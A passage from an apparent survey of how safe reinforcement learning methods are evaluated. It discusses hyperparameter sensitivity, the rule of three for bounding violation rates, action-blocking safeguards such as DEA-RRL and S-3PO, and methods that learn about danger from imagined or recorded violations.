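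The developers' main results use a clip of 0.3. With it, FOCOPS won Point Push at the easiest level easily, with a reward of 64.3 against 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. The developers then varied the clip in shorter runs of 300 million steps with three seeds. The rewards were as follows, with final costs in brackets:

| Clip | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.3 (24.6) | 31.4 (25.2) | 34.0 (25.3) |
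| 0.2 | 74.7 (25.1) | 75.3 (24.9) | 66.7 (25.4) |
| 0.1 | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 82.1 (25.9) |

In the same runs, FOCOPS had a reward of 50.3 and a cost of 24.2. Changing one number unrelated to safety therefore moves FOCOPS from first place to last.

The developers also varied FOCOPS's own settings, but its best reward on Point Push, 71.2 after 500 million steps, was still below those of the other three methods at 0.1. The exact rewards are uncertain because Point Push is one of the two tasks where three seeds gave a misleadingly narrow interval, but a jump from about 25 to about 81 is hard to attribute to chance.

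The costs in the table hardly change. These methods use nearly the whole cost budget whatever the clip, and better settings let them earn more reward within it. PPOSauté's cost, by contrast, depends strongly on a setting that controls how heavily it discounts the safety budget over time. On Point Goal, a value of 0.95 gave a reward of 36.9 and a cost of 99.8, about four times the limit, while 0.999 gave a reward of −0.6 and a cost of 0.2, which is safe but useless.

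A ranking of methods therefore partly reflects how well somebody tuned them. Tuning also adds safety violations, because each setting tried needs its own training run, and the chosen run's score doesn't include violations from the other runs.

### What 128 clean episodes would show

CRAX reports the average cost over 128 test episodes, but not how many of them exceeded the limit. An average of 12 means a total cost of 1,536, which could all come from a single episode of 2,000 steps.

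Suppose a policy does better than that and none of its 128 episodes exceeds the limit. This still doesn't show that it never will. If the true chance of a violation is *p* per episode, the chance of *n* clean episodes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

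Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 128 episodes, it gives an upper bound of about 2.3%. At that violation rate, a robot running 1,000 episodes a day would exceed the limit about 23 times a day. Bringing the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, and bringing it below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The rule assumes that the episodes are independent. If ten seeds each produce a policy that completes 128 clean episodes, pooling them gives 1,280 episodes, and the rule gives about 0.23%. That figure describes these ten policies taken together. For the next policy that the same method produces, the sample size is ten, because each training run either produced a bad policy or didn't. Ten good runs out of ten are compatible with a method that produces a bad policy up to 26% of the time.

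### Two studies of warnings for driving agents

Two 2026 papers by the same two researchers at Iowa State University show several of these problems at once. Driving simulators usually register a violation only when the car collides, so the agent gets no warning. In June, *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) proposed warning the agent with CLIP, an existing vision-language model that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. While a PPO-Lagrangian agent trains, CLIP compares images of the car with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent earns a small bonus reward when the images match descriptions of safe driving. The average match with descriptions of dangerous driving feeds into the penalty weight, which should then rise before many collisions have happened.

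Three months later, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, reported new results for this method. Both papers use MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, in three settings with increasingly dense traffic. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds 100, four times the limit. The catastrophe rates in final tests were:

| Setting | June, without CLIP | June, with CLIP | September, without CLIP | September, with CLIP |
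|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

Each paper reports a statistically clear improvement in one setting, but not the same one. In June it was Medium, where the 95% interval for the change ran from −26 to −5 percentage points. In September it was Hard, with an interval from −21.8 to −3.2, while Easy got clearly worse. The September results don't fit the June paper's explanation that the method should work on Medium, because merging cars give several steps of warning, and struggle on Hard, because things happen too fast in the densest traffic.

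The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, but one of its appendices shows an "earlier evaluation" with the same Medium rates of 41% and 26%. There, Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the reduction disappears under the new procedure. They repeated the experiment with newly trained policies rather than retesting the old ones, ran 50 test episodes per policy instead of 20, and used more seeds on Hard. They also fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each test episode, because the old one had carried over its state from one episode to the next. They made all these changes together, so nobody can say which one removed the reduction.

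On Medium, the table shows that the rate with CLIP barely changed between the two papers, from 26% to 28%, while the rate without CLIP fell from 41% to 26%. The June improvement seems to reflect an unluckily high rate without CLIP more than a good result with it.

Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same configuration. The catastrophe rates of the two sets differed by 7.5 points on Easy, 6.8 on Medium and 8.2 on Hard, and by 11.5 on the four Hard seeds that both sets shared. The September improvement on Hard is 12.2 points, which isn't much larger than the difference between these two attempts at the same experiment. They conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but its size is imprecise. That seems fair, though perhaps a little generous, because only one of the three settings showed a clear improvement.

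Another reason for caution about Hard is that some of the cars may have avoided collisions by not driving much. With CLIP, 28.6% of the test episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

The test roads were also less new than the June paper claimed. MetaDrive turns a seed into a scenario by dividing it by the number of scenarios in the pool and taking the remainder. Tetteh and Fleming had noticed in June that, with a pool of 100, their test seeds from 10,000 to 10,019 landed on scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training pool. They reported enlarging the pool to 10,000 as a fix. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds still landed on scenarios 0 to 19. The September paper recognises this and describes its own tests as in-distribution, meaning that they measure performance in the kind of conditions the agent trained on. (It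 also gives the pool behind the earlier figures as 100, which contradicts the June paper.)

The overlap doesn't favour either method, since both could train on the same roads, but the rates may be lower than they would be on unfamiliar roads. How much lower depends on the number of scenarios in the pool. A run of a million steps allows about 1,000 full-length episodes. If the simulator picks scenarios at random, an agent with a pool of 100 would see each test road about ten times, while an agent with a pool of 10,000 would have about a one in ten chance of seeing it at all.

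The later paper also undermines the idea that CLIP warns of collisions. The June evidence included a single episode in which a danger score rose before a collision. In September, Tetteh and Fleming checked 360 episodes on a simulated racetrack and measured how often the score was higher on a step shortly before a collision than on another collision-free step. A useless score would be higher half the time. CLIP's was higher only 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the policy, how far ahead they looked and whether they adjusted for differences between episodes. The score's effect on the penalty weight was also negligible, at most 0.00036 in any run. They didn't repeat the timing test in MetaDrive, so CLIP may still give a real warning there, but if it did help on Hard, it was almost certainly through the bonus reward.

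On the racetrack, whether CLIP appears to help or harm also depends on the settings of the agent it is compared with. The method with CLIP had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary PPO-Lagrangian agent with closely matched settings and 18.3% for another with a different number of updates, starting penalty and set of seeds. We can't learn much about safe driving from either comparison, because no car completed even the first stage of the track, and the cars that travelled furthest had the highest costs.

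In a third simulator, where a car has to reach a goal among puddles, the results again differed clearly in training but hardly at all when the same policies were tested, as in CRAX. At the end of training, after 2 million steps, the average cost was 25.6 with CLIP and 43.0 without it. In the final tests, which switched off the random part of the agents' actions, the average costs were about 32 and 34, and the catastrophe rates were 11.3% and 12.5%.

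## Safeguards that block unsafe actions: testing with and without them

The methods compared so far are all meant to make the policy itself safer. A safeguard does not change the policy but checks each action before the agent takes it. Like the override on Amodei and colleagues' helicopter, a safeguard can hide a dangerous policy.

### What happens at each step

The policy proposes an action and the safeguard checks it. If the action passes, the agent carries it out; if not, the safeguard substitutes another one. Papers also call these safeguards shields or safety filters.

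A common substitute is the safe action closest to the proposed one. For a proposal *u* in state *x*, the safeguard picks

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{v\,\in\,U_{\text{safe}}(x)}\|v-u\|^2$$

where $U_{\text{safe}}(x)$ is the set of actions that are safe in that state. If a robot near a wall can safely drive at up to 2 metres per second and the policy proposes 5, the robot drives at 2.

The safeguard has to look ahead, because a car that hasn't hit anything yet may already be too close to stop. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) requires *h* after an action to be at least ρ times *h* before it. If *h* is the distance to a wall and ρ is 0.9, a robot 1 metre away may move at most 10 cm closer in the next step and 9 cm in the one after, so it never reaches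 the wall. A predictive safety filter simulates the next several steps and accepts an action only if some later sequence of actions would still bring the system to a state known to be safe. A third option is a recovery policy, a second policy trained only to avoid danger, which takes over whenever an action fails the safety check.

Some safeguards come with a proof that depends on a model of the system. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give their filter an approximate model of a drone and a bound on how far the real drone can depart from it. The guarantee no longer holds if a strong gust makes the drone depart from the model by more than that bound.

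Other safeguards are learned from data and don't need such a model. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) trains a safeguard on recorded safe and unsafe trajectories. Since a deployed agent may reach states that the recordings don't cover, the method gives unfamiliar states lower safety scores. This precaution is sensible but doesn't prove that the safeguard is correct, so evaluators still have to measure how often it is wrong.

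### Four ways to combine training and deployment

The safeguard can be on or off in each phase, and the counts mean something different in each case:

| Training | Deployment | What training violations measure | What test violations measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | The learning policy | The final policy |
| On | Off | The learning policy and the safeguard together | The final policy, without the protection it had in training |
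| Off | On | The learning policy | The safeguard, with a policy that has never met it |
| On | On | The learning policy and the safeguard together | The final policy and the safeguard together |

In the second and fourth rows, the safeguard may be the only reason there were no training violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with a filter may come to rely on it. Only a test with the safeguard off can reveal this reliance, which is also a reason to test language models with their safeguards off.

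### Avoiding dead ends

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned safeguard in several of these combinations. A dead end is a state from which no policy can avoid a violation, such as a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle. The paper's method, DEA-RRL, is designed to intervene only to keep the agent out of dead ends.

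DEA-RRL uses a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted chance of a later violation, to score each proposed action. If the score is below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. An earlier method, Recovery RL, works the same way but calculates the score assuming that the task policy will keep choosing the actions. That policy performs poorly early in training, so many harmless actions get high scores. DEA-RRL assumes that the recovery policy will take over, so far fewer actions get high scores.

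If every dead end leads to a violation within *H* steps and the critic discounts the future by γ, any action that leads into a dead end scores at least γ^*H*, which can therefore serve as the threshold. With γ = 0.9 and *H* = 5, the threshold is 0.59, and blocking every action that scores 0.59 or more keeps the agent out of all dead ends. The proof assumes that the environment has no randomness and the critic makes no errors. Neither assumption holds for Zhang and colleagues, so they set the threshold low as a precaution.

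They trained the critic and the recovery policy beforehand on recordings of an ordinary SAC agent and of random actions, keeping only the 100 steps before each violation. They did not include the violations in those recordings in their count of training violations.

The experiments used five navigation tasks in which an episode ends at the first violation. Zhang and colleagues adjusted each method's safety threshold to give similar final safety, which makes the other differences easier to interpret. The table gives the number of violations in training, with the share of test episodes that had a violation in brackets:

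| Task | SAC | WCSAC | Recovery RL | DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 1,642 (4.3%) | 1,453 (0.8%) | 311 (3.8%) | 119 (2.3%) |
| DynamicEnv | 3,330 (51.9%) | 1,451 (6.9%) | 92 (0%) | 86 (1.8%) |
| PointGoal1 | 12,375 (75.3%) | 5,739 (5.5%) | 408 (7.8%) | 236 (3.5%) |
| CarGoal1 | 14,850 (73.0%) | 6,199 (3.5%) | 1,006 (4.3%) | 786 (9.1%) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 31,450 (90.8%) | 10,825 (1.3%) | 546 (22.0%) | 706 (4.8%) |

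On PointGoal1, the gap between WCSAC's 5.5% and DEA-RRL's 3.5% could be chance, since each figure comes from 500 test episodes. But WCSAC had 24 times as many violations as DEA-RRL in training. It has no safeguard and had to learn which actions were unsafe by taking them. DEA-RRL also earned more reward than WCSAC (14.1 against 7.8), while Recovery RL blocked so many actions that it earned only 1.2.

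On other tasks, violations in training and in tests match only loosely. On DoggoGoal1, Recovery RL had fewer training violations than DEA-RRL but more than four times DEA-RRL's violation rate in tests.

A fifth method, IQL, learned entirely from recordings, so it had no violations during training. Its policies committed violations in 9.5% of test episodes on the easiest task and 94% on CarGoal1.

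The paper doesn't make clear whether DEA-RRL's safeguard was on during the tests in the table. The caption describes tests of the task policy, which suggests that the safeguard was off, but the paper also says that it measures corrections in both training and testing. DEA-RRL's 3.5% could therefore be the failure rate of the policy alone or of the policy with its safeguard.

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of the safeguards more clearly in a second experiment. They took SAC policies trained without any protection and added each safeguard only during testing. On PointGoal1, DEA-RRL's safeguard cut the violation rate from 75.3% to 0%. The policy itself had not changed, so the whole improvement came from the safeguard, which replaced the policy's action on 27.5% of steps. Reward fell from 12.6 to 10.6.

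On DoggoGoal1, DEA-RRL's safeguard cut violations from 90.8% to 0.2% but acted on 78% of steps, so the recovery policy chose most of the actions. Recovery RL's safeguard would rank best of the three on violations alone, with none in 500 episodes, but it took over on 98.7% of steps and left a reward of 0.75, compared with 17.0 for SAC alone and 13.3 with DEA-RRL's safeguard.

Frequent intervention doesn't ensure safety either. On PointGoal1, Recovery RL's safeguard acted on 54.6% of steps, twice as often as DEA-RRL's, and still let through violations in 11.6% of episodes.

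### S-3PO: taking the safeguard away

*Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents S-3PO, a method for training a policy that stays safe after the safeguard is removed. Because a safeguard prevents the accidents from which the agent would normally learn, S-3PO replaces them with an imagined cost.

The safeguard, called ISSA, uses a simulator to predict a danger score φ for each proposed action. If the score is too high, ISSA substitutes the closest acceptable action. The imagined cost is the difference between the two predictions:

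$$\Delta\phi=\phi(\text{after the proposed action})-\phi(\text{after the safe action})$$

If the proposed action would bring φ to 0.3 and the safe action would bring it to −0.1, the imagined cost is the difference, 0.4. The robot takes the safe action, but the learning method still counts the 0.4 and trains the robot to keep the largest imagined cost in an episode at or below zero.

The imagined cost reflects that a slight turn of the wheel matters much more beside a pillar than in an open field. Penalizing the size of the correction is simpler but ignores this difference, and it led to a higher cost rate in a direct comparison on one task.

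Sun and colleagues trained with the safeguard on and then tested without it. The most informative comparison is with TRPO-ISSA, which has the same safeguard in training but no imagined cost. These are average episode costs at the end of training, from two seeds, together with the number of corrections per training step:

| Task | TRPO-ISSA, on | TRPO-ISSA, off | Corrections per step | S-3PO, on | S-3PO, off | Corrections per step |
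|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.271 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.171 | 0.034 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0.071 | 0.691 | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.000 | 0.260 | 0.124 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.206 | 0.354 | 0.032 | 0.267 | 0.344 | 0.032 |

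On Swimmer, TRPO-ISSA had no violations at the end of training, but its cost was 0.260 once the safeguard was turned off. Plain TRPO, which never had a safeguard, had a cost of 0.384, so TRPO-ISSA's policy had learned only a little about avoiding violations without the safeguard. On the task with pillars, where each step in contact with a pillar has a cost of 1, removing the safeguard raised TRPO-ISSA's cost almost tenfold. This brought it close to the costs of TRPO-Lagrangian (0.663) and CPO (0.566), which were both trained without a safeguard.

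S-3PO did much better on most tasks, though among the pillars it earned 22% less reward than TRPO-ISSA in the same test. With eight hazards, S-3PO had no cost in training but a cost of 0.171 without the safeguard, twice TRPO-ISSA's, even though it needed a tenth as many corrections. Two seeds are too few to make much of that difference, but the first row also shows that a correction isn't the same as a prevented violation. TRPO-ISSA's safeguard corrected actions on 27% of steps, yet the policy caused no harm without it, so many of the blocked actions must have been harmless.

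The other awkward result came from Walker, a two-legged robot. The paper's abstract claims zero training violations, but S-3PO's cost was 0.267 with the safeguard on, slightly above plain TRPO's 0.240. The safeguard's guarantee assumes a mobile platform whose controls can produce any needed acceleration and turn, at most one dangerous obstacle at a time, very short time steps and a perfect simulator. A walking robot probably breaks the first assumption. S-3PO's cost rate over all of training was a third of TRPO's, so the safeguard helped, but it clearly failed at times.

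Sun and colleagues prove that if a policy never has a positive imagined cost, it will behave identically and safely without the safeguard. This is almost true by definition, because removing a safeguard that never acts changes nothing. The proof doesn't extend to a policy that needs few corrections on average. At 0.034 corrections per step, a 1,000-step episode contains about 34. Without the safeguard, the robot misses the first of these and is then on a path it may never have seen in training.

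### Action aliasing

TRPO-ISSA's policies had millions of steps in which to learn from the safeguard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain why a policy can learn so little from being corrected. The robot in the earlier example can safely drive at up to 2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 3, 5 or 9, the robot drives at 2 every time, ends up in the same place and earns the same reward, so nothing in the data shows that 3 was a better proposal than 9. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

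The effect reaches the policy through the critic, which estimates how good each action is. Training moves the policy towards actions with higher estimates, but beyond the boundary the true value is constant. A policy that proposes a speed of 9 therefore gets no push back towards 2, even if the best speed is 1.5. With several controls, the value is constant only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so the policy can still improve along the boundary.

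Researchers disagree about which action the critic should learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed action, because otherwise the critic credits results to actions the agent never took. Zhang and colleagues record the proposed action and treat the safeguard as part of the environment. Neither choice removes the aliasing, because a critic trained on executed actions gets no data on 9, and one trained on proposed actions learns that 9 works as well as 2.

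Another design builds the safeguard into the policy and calculates how changes in the proposal affect the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable result is the same as when the safeguard is part of the environment. But learning can be harder, because the calculated effect in the perpendicular direction is exactly zero, whereas with the safeguard in the environment, the critic's errors usually leave some slope. On a simulated quadrotor, using a learning algorithm called TD3, the return was −66.3 with the safeguard in the policy and −49.4 with it in the environment.

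The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. With a weight of 1, proposals of 3, 5 and 9 cost 1, 9 and 49, so the policy again has a reason to prefer 3. Markgraf and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 2 with the safeguard as part of the environment. These are some of the results, with A2C as a second learning algorithm:

| Task, algorithm and weight | Interventions, no penalty | Interventions, penalty | Return, no penalty | Return, penalty |
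|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, A2C, 1 | 199.9 | 64.0 | −66.1 | −50.3 |
| Home energy system, A2C, 2 | 17.5 | 2.2 | −14.1 | −13.4 |
| Pendulum, TD3, 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −11.5 | −45.5 |
| Navigation, A2C, 1 | 56.9 | 100.0 | −19.5 | −50.2 |

On the quadrotor, the penalty cut interventions by two-thirds and improved the return. On the pendulum, there was no problem for the penalty to fix, and it only made the return worse. In the navigation task, it increased the number of interventions. An obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal in that task, so the best route runs along the edge of what is safe, and it is hard to set a penalty that discourages unsafe proposals without hurting task performance. A penalty weight of 0.1 did much less damage on the pendulum and navigation tasks.

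The safeguard is guaranteed to prevent violations in every run in this table, so the violation count would be zero for all of them, including the quadrotor policy that needed about 200 corrections per episode and the one that needed 64.

### If the safeguard stays on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues accept that an agent may grow dependent on the filter, but they don't consider this a problem if the filter will also be there in deployment. People will then use the policy and filter together, so it makes sense to train and test them together.

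Practical evidence supports training a policy with its safety filter. A policy trained without the filter may keep choosing actions that would violate a constraint, and the filter's repeated corrections can make the machine jerk back and forth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues call this chattering, and measure it by how much the control signal changes from one step to the next. When they added a filter to a small drone that had trained without one, it followed its path poorly. A drone that had trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

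*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not limit what the agent can achieve. The filter can keep the agent in the safe set while the learning method focuses on the task, and the best policy it can find there is still the best safe policy. However, the quadrotor results show that a learning method can end up well short of that policy.

The argument for testing the combined system doesn't apply to a robot that must be deployed without its filter, because only a test without the filter shows how the robot will behave in deployment. Yang and colleagues wanted a humanoid robot to climb stairs without a filter because its computer has little time for extra calculations and its sensors are noisy. They filtered its actions in simulation, added a reward for proposing safe ones, and then ran the real robot without the filter.

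When the filter stays on, a violation count needs several other figures beside it, including the number and size of the filter's interventions, preferably over time. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter heavily corrected a drifting car early in training and corrected it less as the policy improved. A final total would hide this good sign.

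A filter can also reduce performance. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, point out that adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system circle endlessly, drift away without limit or settle in the wrong place. For example, if a robot's controller pushes it towards a goal behind a pillar and the filter cancels the push, the robot can stay in front of the pillar and never reach the goal, while recording no safety violations.

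The report should also include the safeguard's failures, both violations that happened while it was on and steps on which it found no safe action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prevent some of these steps by rejecting any starting state from which their filter can't find a safe plan. That works in training, but after deployment a gust can push a drone into such a state.

Even when the filter will stay on, a test with it off is worth running in a simulator, because safeguards can break. If the safeguard is out of action in a share *q* of episodes, the overall violation rate is

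$$v=(1-q)\,v_{\text{on}}+q\,v_{\text{off}}$$

For the SAC policy on PointGoal1, $v_{\text{off}}$ is 75.3%. If the safeguard is not working in one episode in 1,000, this adds about 0.08 percentage points to the violation rate. That is small compared with the uncertainty in $v_{\text{on}}$, since 500 test episodes without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

The formula treats outages as independent of the policy's actions. But a safeguard can also fail when it has to make a correction, so a policy that needs more corrections gives the safeguard more chances to fail. Among the eight pillars, TRPO-ISSA needed about 352 corrections per 1,000 steps and S-3PO about 23. If one correction in 100,000 failed, TRPO-ISSA would have about 3.5 failures in 1,000 full-length episodes and S-3PO about 0.2.

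## Learning about danger without entering it: imagined and recorded violations

Even without a safeguard, an agent can miss the experiences that would teach it what to avoid if its usual path in training doesn't pass near any hazards. It then finishes training with a low violation count and may run into the first hazard it meets during deployment.

An agent can learn about danger without entering it by training on imagined or recorded violations. S-3PO uses an imagined cost for single actions, while other methods imagine whole trajectories or reuse old recordings. The reported number of training violations can be very low for these methods, but it often leaves out violations that occurred while the data was being collected.

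### Hypothetical trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, a method that asks a user about situations the agent has never been in. It first trains a model on recorded behaviour to predict the result of each action. It then uses this model to generate hypothetical trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A reward model learns to predict these labels, and each label has a fixed reward. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −10, a step that the reward model gives a 90% chance of being neutral and a 10% chance of being unsafe scores −1. The agent then plans by trying out action sequences in the prediction model and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

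ReQueST looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which several copies of the reward model disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward, which expose mistakes that the agent would otherwise exploit
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which check that the model has the right idea of danger
- those least like anything the user has already labelled

In each case, it looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

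$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where *J* measures the quality it is looking for, *p* is how likely the trajectory is under the prediction model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. If λ is 0, the trajectory can include impossible jumps.

The clearest safety test was a navigation task on a square, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started in one corner, near the goal, during training, and in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way, during the test. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two baselines that received feedback only on places the agent visited in training. One moved the agent at random, and the other sent it toward the highest predicted reward. The opposite corner was at least 140 steps away, and neither baseline steered the agent there.

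The researchers measured how many unsafe states the reward model recognised and how often the deployed agent got caught in the trap. ReQueST's model recognised all of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The baselines' models recognised none and their agents failed 75% of the time, because they had avoided unsafe states during training. Both approaches had few or no violations in training, so the training count did not reveal this difference.

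Reddy and colleagues set up the experiment to favour ReQueST, and they call this part of it a sanity check. They set λ to 0 and made each hypothetical trajectory a single jump from the start to any point on the square, so ReQueST could query users about the trap without finding a route to it. They also wrote the prediction model by hand, simulated the users, and ran only three seeds. When they started the agents in the training corner for the test instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. The result shows that an agent can crash because it has never encountered a hazard, but not how common such crashes are.

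In a harder task, a car racing game seen from above, ReQueST learned its prediction model from recordings of random driving. Random driving can take the car off the road, which counts as unsafe in this game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data may involve unsafe states, but argue that any violations can be spread over every later task that uses the same model. For example, 500 violations in the recordings would come to 50 per task if ten tasks used the model, but 500 if only one did.

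### When people do the exploring

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced both the random exploration and the simulated users with people. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena had no walls, and falling off the edge counted as a violation.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours steering through the arenas and recorded about 15,000 trajectories. They were told to explore thoroughly without falling. Another ten hours went into rating imagined video clips by drawing a curve that had to drop to its lowest value whenever the agent came too close to the edge.

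ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than R2D2, a standard reinforcement learning method. Even in its best case, R2D2 fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. But R2D2 learned the task better, collecting all three apples on average, while ReQueST collected two.

All of ReQueST's training falls were mistakes by the contractors. Excluding them would make its advantage over R2D2 look far larger. Rahtz and colleagues were right to include them, because a fall from a real cliff would damage a robot about as much whether a person or a program was driving it.

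They also repeated the procedure after deleting every trajectory that contained a violation. The deployed agent was about as safe as before, so it hadn't needed examples of falls. The low ratings near the edge were apparently enough. But the falls had still happened, so training the second agent involved as many human mistakes as training the first.

This approach works less well where there is no visible warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly. They suggest the robot could learn from dropping plastic cups, which would still be violations but would do much less damage.

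Rahtz and colleagues found that their prediction model wasn't good enough to use for testing the finished agent as well, so it couldn't remove all risk before deployment. The model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough, and apples sometimes appeared and disappeared. A perfect safety record in such a model would be weak evidence about safety in the real arena.

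### A training count of zero

A newer test shows how easily a count can leave out the recordings. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) used the car racing game again to test a method called DROPJ. Their ReQueST implementation took over three minutes to compute each hypothetical clip, or about four hours for 75 clips. In DROPJ, a person instead drives in the learned model for five minutes and deliberately leaves the road at times.

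The person then says whether each clip in a pair is safe before comparing the two. A safe clip always beats an unsafe one, while a preference between two safe clips gets less weight. With these safety questions, the deployed car spent clearly less time on the grass than with plain preferences, but it scored somewhat lower than the best version without them. When a second person labelled the clips, the resulting car never touched the grass in ten test episodes, though that is too few to rule out occasional trips onto it.

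DROPJ needs accurate labels for unsafe clips. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the answers to pairs that involved an unsafe clip, it tolerated error rates of up to about 10% but broke down beyond 15%. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only 2% of such pairs that both had answered.

Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ as completely safe during training, with zero unsafe states. A conventional agent that learned on the track spent about 50,000 steps on the grass. The zero is correct for the period they call training, in which the agent never drives on the real track. But the learned model came from 600 recorded episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers drove safely in most of this recorded driving and sometimes took unsafe actions on purpose. They treat the recordings as past data that a developer would already have, though they made the recordings for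 the experiment.

The paper doesn't report how many recorded steps were unsafe. If the share was 1%, the recordings contain 6,000 unsafe steps. The total would exceed the conventional agent's 50,000 only if the share was above 8.3%, so the advantage is probably real. But the 50,000 should be compared with the number of unsafe steps in the recordings, perhaps several thousand, rather than with zero.

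Imagined danger also resembles the danger in the recordings, which limits what the agent can recognise. The car still drove adequately when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but its performance fell sharply when they changed both. A low count of violations during training would again not have predicted this drop. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate green with danger and grey with safety.

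### Violations already in the data

Some methods need recordings of violations to work. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm on tasks inspired by the game Operation, in which the arm must lift an object out of a box without touching the box. The agent first learns a set of movements, or skills, from recordings of many tasks. It then learns a new task by combining these skills, which is much faster than starting from individual motor commands.

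An earlier method, PARROT, learns skills in a similar way, and Slack and colleagues gave it only safe and successful examples. One might expect this to make it cautious. But a model that has never seen an unsafe action has no reason to rate it as unlikely, and PARROT often gave unsafe actions a high probability. SAFER learns from both kinds of example. Leaving out a term that keeps the training stable, it maximises

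$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}})-\lambda\log p(a_{\text{unsafe}})$$

which makes safe actions more likely and unsafe ones less likely. Here λ sets how much weight the unsafe examples get.

Slack and colleagues then trained each method on six tasks for 50,000 steps per task. SAC learned without the recordings. The table gives the average number of violations during these steps, with the success rate in brackets:

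| Task | SAC | PARROT | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045 (0%) | 6,332 (0%) | 610 (21.0%) |
| 2 | 876 (0%) | 307 (12.8%) | 51 (87.4%) |
| 3 | 1,055 (0%) | 13 (25.7%) | 10 (89.3%) |
| 4 | 2,736 (0%) | 541 (16.1%) | 455 (28.1%) |
| 5 | 2,188 (0%) | 2,414 (33.9%) | 1,707 (54.4%) |
| 6 | 756 (2.3%) | 932 (6.3%) | 7 (83.3%) |

SAFER had the fewest violations and the highest success rate on every task, although its lead over PARROT on tasks 3 and 4 was small compared with the variation between runs. PARROT, which learned only from safe examples, had more violations than SAC, which had no examples, on three of the six tasks.

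These counts start when the agent begins to practise the new task. Before that, a scripted controller with random noise took 1,000,000 recorded steps, which Slack and colleagues labelled as safe or unsafe. They don't report how many were unsafe. Over the six tasks, SAFER had 2,840 violations, 6,816 fewer than SAC's 9,656. If more than 0.7% of the recorded steps were unsafe, the recordings contain more violations than SAFER avoided. A noisy script that steers towards an object inside a box could easily touch the box that often.

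This comparison is slightly unfair to SAFER. SAC had learned almost nothing after 50,000 steps, so it would have needed many more steps, and probably many more violations, to become useful. The recordings can also be reused for other tasks. SAFER avoided about 1,100 violations per task, so if the recordings contain 10,000 violations, it would avoid about as many over nine tasks. The recorded violations don't affect the comparison between SAFER and PARROT, because both depend on the same recording effort, even though PARROT discards the unsafe part.

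Learning from recorded violations is still common practice. *OSIL* (2026) infers what is unsafe from whole trajectories marked as undesirable, without a label for each step. The paper argues for this approach because online learning can be risky and accurate costs are hard to specify, while examples of bad behaviour are often available.

### Tuning runs and simulators

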